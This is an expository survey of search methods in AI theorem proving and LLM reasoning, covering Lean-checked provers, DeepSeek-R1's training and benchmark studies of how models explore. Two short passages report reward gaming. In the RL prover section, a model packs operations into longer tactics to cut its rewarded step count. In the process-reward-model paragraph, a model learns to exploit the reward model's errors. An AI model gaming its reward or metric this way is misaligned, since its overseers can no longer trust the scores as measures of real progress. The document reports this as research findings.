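Many recent provers don't use tree search. They write a whole proof, check it with Lean, and repair any errors. Their results are just as sound as AlphaProof's, because soundness comes from Lean, not the search. The methods therefore need to be compared only on how many proofs they find with the same amount of compute.

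Among small models, tree search is still competitive. With 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, the 1.7-billion-parameter tree search prover of Wang and colleagues reached 79.9%, compared with 76.6% for a model of the same size that writes whole proofs. But the tree search prover also used a separate 8-billion-parameter model to look up useful theorems. When a rule-based program did this instead, the rate fell to 75.8%. Two larger whole-proof models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached 86.1% and 84.6%. The budgets also differ, since an attempt can include up to 8,192 simulations for the tree search prover but is a single written proof for a whole-proof model.

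Reinforcement learning also moved some of this prover's work from the search tree into individual tactics. On problems it could solve throughout training, its average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the typical tactic became more than three times as long and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Training rewarded proofs with few steps, and the model learned to pack several operations into one. Wang and colleagues think it also learned to plan better, but part of the drop in steps comes only from this packing. Even when correctness is checked perfectly, a search can do well on its measure of effort without reducing the work as much as intended.

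Kripner and Straka found that duplicate suggestions reduced NanoProof's choice of tactics at 32% of nodes. They used Gumbel sampling to limit how often suggestions could begin with the same token, which raised the success rate by two percentage points at 16 simulations. The whole system reached 50.8% on miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can match large general models using the same amount of computation.

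For large models, the evidence favors a simple loop. In h1, the system of Moalla and colleagues, a general language model edits a proof, gets immediate feedback from Lean, and can look up theorems. After a rejected submission, it summarizes what it has learned and continues. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. In h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50 for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem, and 64 for about $5. These models are newer and have much broader training than AlphaProof's network, so the results are not due to the loop alone.

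A fairer test gives h1 and AlphaProof Nexus the same language model. AlphaProof Nexus, the more elaborate system, develops proof sketches, has language models rate them, and runs several provers in parallel, including AlphaProof. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $121 per success, while the full AlphaProof Nexus succeeded 76% of the time at $317 per success. On a sixth problem, Erdős 125, all 16 h1 attempts failed when Lean timed out, but AlphaProof Nexus found a proof.

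The simple loop can spend its budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. Including the cost of failures, one long h1 attempt reached the 82.5% success rate for $138, while three shorter attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates. Starting over can help when a model is stuck on a bad idea, but it also throws away useful work. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues on a single problem chosen from the 2025 Putnam, repeatedly correcting an informal solution led to a Lean proof in five rounds, whereas ten rounds of independent solutions did not.

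Tree search and language model agents can also work together. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, which combines MCTS with informal reasoning and reached gold-medal performance at the 2025 IMO. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested whether tree search helps with writing programs for 423 specifications and proving them correct in Lean. A plain agent with GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls each.

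Yao then built two tree searches in which a language model decides where to branch. One branches from partial proofs, and the other from an agent's complete working history. The second solved a wider range of moderately difficult specifications than the plain agent and used fewer tokens. The plain agent did better on the hardest ones, apparently because it could keep working without interruption. On Erdős 125, however, the more elaborate system succeeded where the simple loop failed, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which method is better.

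## Search inside the model's own reasoning

Simple loops do well in theorem proving partly because a strong language model does much of the searching itself. Before it answers, it writes a long chain of reasoning, trying ideas, rejecting some and returning to others. Asked to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, it might start with 7 − 4 = 3, find no way to use the second 8, and go back to try 8 ÷ 8 = 1. A search tree could contain the same steps, but no outside program records these or decides which to try next.

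### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to search in text

*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

The first version of the model, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded correct final answers in the required format. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average. The program did not specifically reward backtracking, but the answers grew longer and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school math contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

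DeepSeek had also tried MCTS. It had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps, searched over these steps with a value function, and trained both the model and the value function on the answers the search found. AlphaZero improves by repeating such a cycle, but DeepSeek couldn't get it to work at scale, for two reasons. Text offers exponentially more continuations than chess, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, which could leave the model stuck with a mediocre solution. The value function also had to judge small steps accurately, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that kept improving.

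Process reward models (PRMs) had similar problems. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A model trained against a PRM also learned to exploit its errors, and retraining the PRM took more computation.

DeepSeek had difficulty using these methods to train a better model, but it doesn't conclude that they can't work. It reports that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can improve answers when paired with an already trained value function, and that process reward models (PRMs) are good at ranking finished answers. Later that year, *DeepSearch* (2025) built MCTS into reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Each of its nodes adds at most 256 tokens, so it doesn't have to define a reasoning step.

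### What happens to the guarantees

The proofs for explicit search rely on records that a chain of reasoning doesn't include. UCT counts how often it has tried each action, and Levin tree search keeps a list of open nodes ordered by depth and probability. A model reasoning in text may retry a dead end, never return to a neglected step, or stop at the first answer that looks right. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports invalid steps and redundant exploration in several leading models of the time, and argues that performance drops sharply as problems become more complex.

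A sound checker can still reject every wrong answer, and a token limit still caps the effort. But guarantees of convergence and completeness, and bounds on the effort needed to find a solution, apply only if someone can show that the model follows a suitable search rule.

Reading a model's text isn't enough to show whether the model is searching. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compared small models trained to find connections in graphs. Those trained to write out step-by-step proofs produced text that looked like a search, but they relied on shortcuts and did poorly on problems that needed more steps than the training problems. Other models, which reasoned internally without writing anything, had learned a forward search and handled the longer problems.

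Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, worked out what a model would have to do for a bound to hold. In their setting, the model makes one attempt after another and keeps all of them in its context, the text it can see. After each failure it names a faulty step, and this lowers the step's raw score by η in later attempts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of attempts before it finds a solution is at most

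$$T=\tilde O\!\left(nWm+\frac{nW}{p\,\eta}\,\ln\frac1\gamma+\frac{1}{p^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

Here n is the number of steps in a solution and W is the largest number of options per step. The per-step coverage γ is the smallest probability of choosing a correct next step while the attempt is still on track. Once the model has made the same mistake m times, it must identify the earliest wrong step with probability at least p.

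For a problem with 20 steps, three options per step, γ = 0.3, p = 0.5, η = 1 and m = 0, the constants from the proof give at least a 90% chance of success after about 4,100 attempts. If each step has a 30% chance of being right, it would take 29 billion independent attempts on average to succeed. But at 1,000 tokens each, the 4,100 attempts might require the model to keep about four million tokens in its context.

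The advantage comes from finding the earliest error, because rejecting an early step rules out everything that follows from it. If the model notices errors only in the second half of each n-step attempt, its chance of choosing the right first step may not change during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, which is about 1,000 attempts for 20 steps and 10¹⁵ for 100.

Wolf and colleagues planted errors in simple arithmetic, and a model with 4 billion parameters could find them, though sometimes after a delay. The theorem also assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has rejected. However, Wolf and colleagues found that current reasoning models return to rejected steps, sometimes in loops, and that this explains many of the models' failures.

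### Exploring with 48 queries

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, measured how well models explore when nobody gives them a search rule. They used three tasks in which a model has a fixed number of queries to find the best solution it can:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point on a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones.
- In TreeSearch, each of 772 nodes has a hidden value. The model can query any node next to one it has already seen. Three branches are traps, whose values rise early but then hardly improve. Three others start low and rise steadily to the best values.
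- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which a random guess meets one time in 16.

The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. The TreeSearch program picks its next node at random, favoring nodes whose parents have high values. The table shows the best value found with 48 queries as a share of the maximum, averaged over at least 40 runs. In the split-run column, the model makes four separate attempts with 12 queries each, and only the best result counts.

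| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | TreeSearch, split runs | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
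| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | – | 0.84 |

None of the ten model settings tested beat the simple program on any task. In TreeSearch, models often looked at several branches, then chose one and followed it to the end even if it was poor. A larger budget helped less than it should have. GPT-5 went from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60, while the simple program reached 0.94 with 36.

Splitting the budget can't beat the best possible single run, because a single run could make all the same queries. It still helped most models, which shows that their single runs were far from the best possible. If a model commits to a trap 70% of the time, four independent runs all end in traps only 24% of the time. More generally, splitting helps when a longer run adds little. If a full run succeeds 40% of the time and a quarter-length run 20%, at least one of four independent quarter-length runs succeeds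 59% of the time.

Qwen2.5-7B also did better when the researchers replaced its full history with an organized summary several times per run. With the best number of summaries for each task, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 in HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 in TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 in MaxSatSearch. The TreeSearch summary listed the best node so far and all unexplored neighbors, which is the record an explicit tree search keeps. The model still chose every query itself, so part of its weakness was in keeping track of what it had seen.

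These results provide little evidence about the best reasoning models. The researchers ran GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning, which limits how much it can search internally. They tested more reasoning only on three small models, where it raised some scores and lowered others. The tasks also contain deliberate traps, although the simple programs handled them.

### A small transformer that provably learns to backtrack

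*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training can produce a known search rule inside a model. The agent moves through a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none, and one leaf is the goal. It sees the current node's name and whether it is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can move down to a child or up to the parent. Its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it repeats an action at the same node or attempts an impossible one.

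The model is a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its two attention heads pick out relevant entries from the history. After training, one head finds the actions the agent has already taken at the current node and makes them unlikely. The other makes the agent more likely to go up from a wrong leaf and down from an inner node. Once the agent has tried every child, going up is the most likely action left.

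The result is depth-first search in random order. The agent explores each branch completely before leaving it and crosses each connection at most twice, so it reaches the goal in fewer than 2N moves in a tree of N nodes. The search is therefore complete and bounded in effort, except for a small probability ε of failure.

Training has two stages. On trees of depth 1, the agent learns to avoid repeated actions and to backtrack from wrong leaves. On deeper trees, its success rate is still at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1) for depth l, because it doesn't reliably leave an inner node after trying all its children. The second stage freezes most of the weights and trains the rest on trees of depth 2. The agent then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any tree of this kind up to depth L, wherever the goal is.

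To generalize to deeper trees, the designer must fix L in advance and train more precisely for larger values. The failure rate on depth-2 trees has to fall to ε^1.02/k^L, which is about one failure in 11 million for ten children per node, L = 5 and ε = 1%. The number of training steps in the proof also grows in proportion to k^L.

The proof assumes that training uses exact average gradients instead of estimates from samples, that most attention weights are set to zero from the start, and that the goal is equally likely to lie below each child. In experiments with three children per node and sampled training data, the agent also generalized up to depth 4. Yang and colleagues also proved that when some branches are more likely to contain the goal, a suitable discount makes it optimal to try the most likely branch first, and that their transformer can carry out this strategy. The evidence that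 training finds the strategy comes only from experiments.

For a deployed agent, web pages don't have unique names, dead ends aren't labeled, and some actions can't be reversed. Its language model also chooses among countless possible texts, and the model's billions of weights have no simple structure fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues could compare the trained weights with a construction known to perform depth-first search. To extend their guarantee to a deployed agent, someone would have to do something similar for its language model and show that the environment meets the assumptions.

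### Does a strong model still need an outer tree?

One argument against an outer tree is cost. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an MCTS tree for one math problem used up to 20 million tokens, or about $100, because the search estimated each node's value by playing out many complete solutions. The search also kept leaving high-scoring nodes, which the researchers attribute to the exploration bonus. On a set of 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,800 tokens per problem, from under 7,000 for easy problems to over 18,000 for the hardest. As Wei and colleagues point out, strong models often overthink simple questions, which makes running them inside a tree even more expensive.

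Unlike independent samples, a chain of reasoning can also use earlier failures to guide later attempts. DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised its accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%, far below the 79.8% that R1 reached with a single attempt. The two models differ in training as well as in how they search, so the gap isn't due to backtracking alone.

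But R1 itself benefited from an outer procedure. DeepSeek reports that the model's reasoning sometimes gets stuck on a wrong path, and that majority voting raised its accuracy to 86.7%. For 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 answers was correct. The contest has 30 problems, so choosing perfectly among the answers would have solved only one more than voting did, which left little for a more elaborate procedure to gain.

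The best division between sequential and parallel work depends on the task. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with equal computation, using tiny models of 17 and 38 million parameters. One model learned to write out a depth-first search, including its mistakes, while the other learned only correct solutions and made several independent attempts. Independent attempts did better at CountDown, which is like the Game of 24 with varying targets, and backtracking did better at Sudoku. In CountDown, the backtracking model had copied the inefficient search in its training data. Reinforcement learning then helped it find better strategies, whereas the other model improved at single attempts but gained less from repeated ones. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the model did best on easy questions by only revising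 its previous answers, and on harder ones by combining revision with independent attempts.

As of late 2026, there is little evidence from comparisons at equal compute. *CHART* (2026) trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with about 25 calls to a search tool. The version that sent several calls at once scored four percentage points higher than the version that sent them one by one, and the one-by-one version processed 2.5 times as many input tokens. The test had 150 questions, so the difference is only six questions. The experiment also compares two ways of gathering information, not an outer tree with internal search. A direct test would give the same strong reasoning model the same number of tokens with and without a tree.

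An outer structure is easier to justify when someone needs a guarantee. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), explicit search makes the process easier to observe and controls when the model commits to an intermediate step, though it doesn't ensure recovery from errors. A program outside the model can also divide the budget among branches, stop a branch that uses too much, and block an action such as placing an order. A model that searches within its own reasoning may follow the same rules, but nothing forces it to.

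A very simple outer program can run complete attempts independently, give each the same token limit, and pass every answer to a sound checker. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, however the model searches internally. But the user rarely knows the success rate for a new problem.
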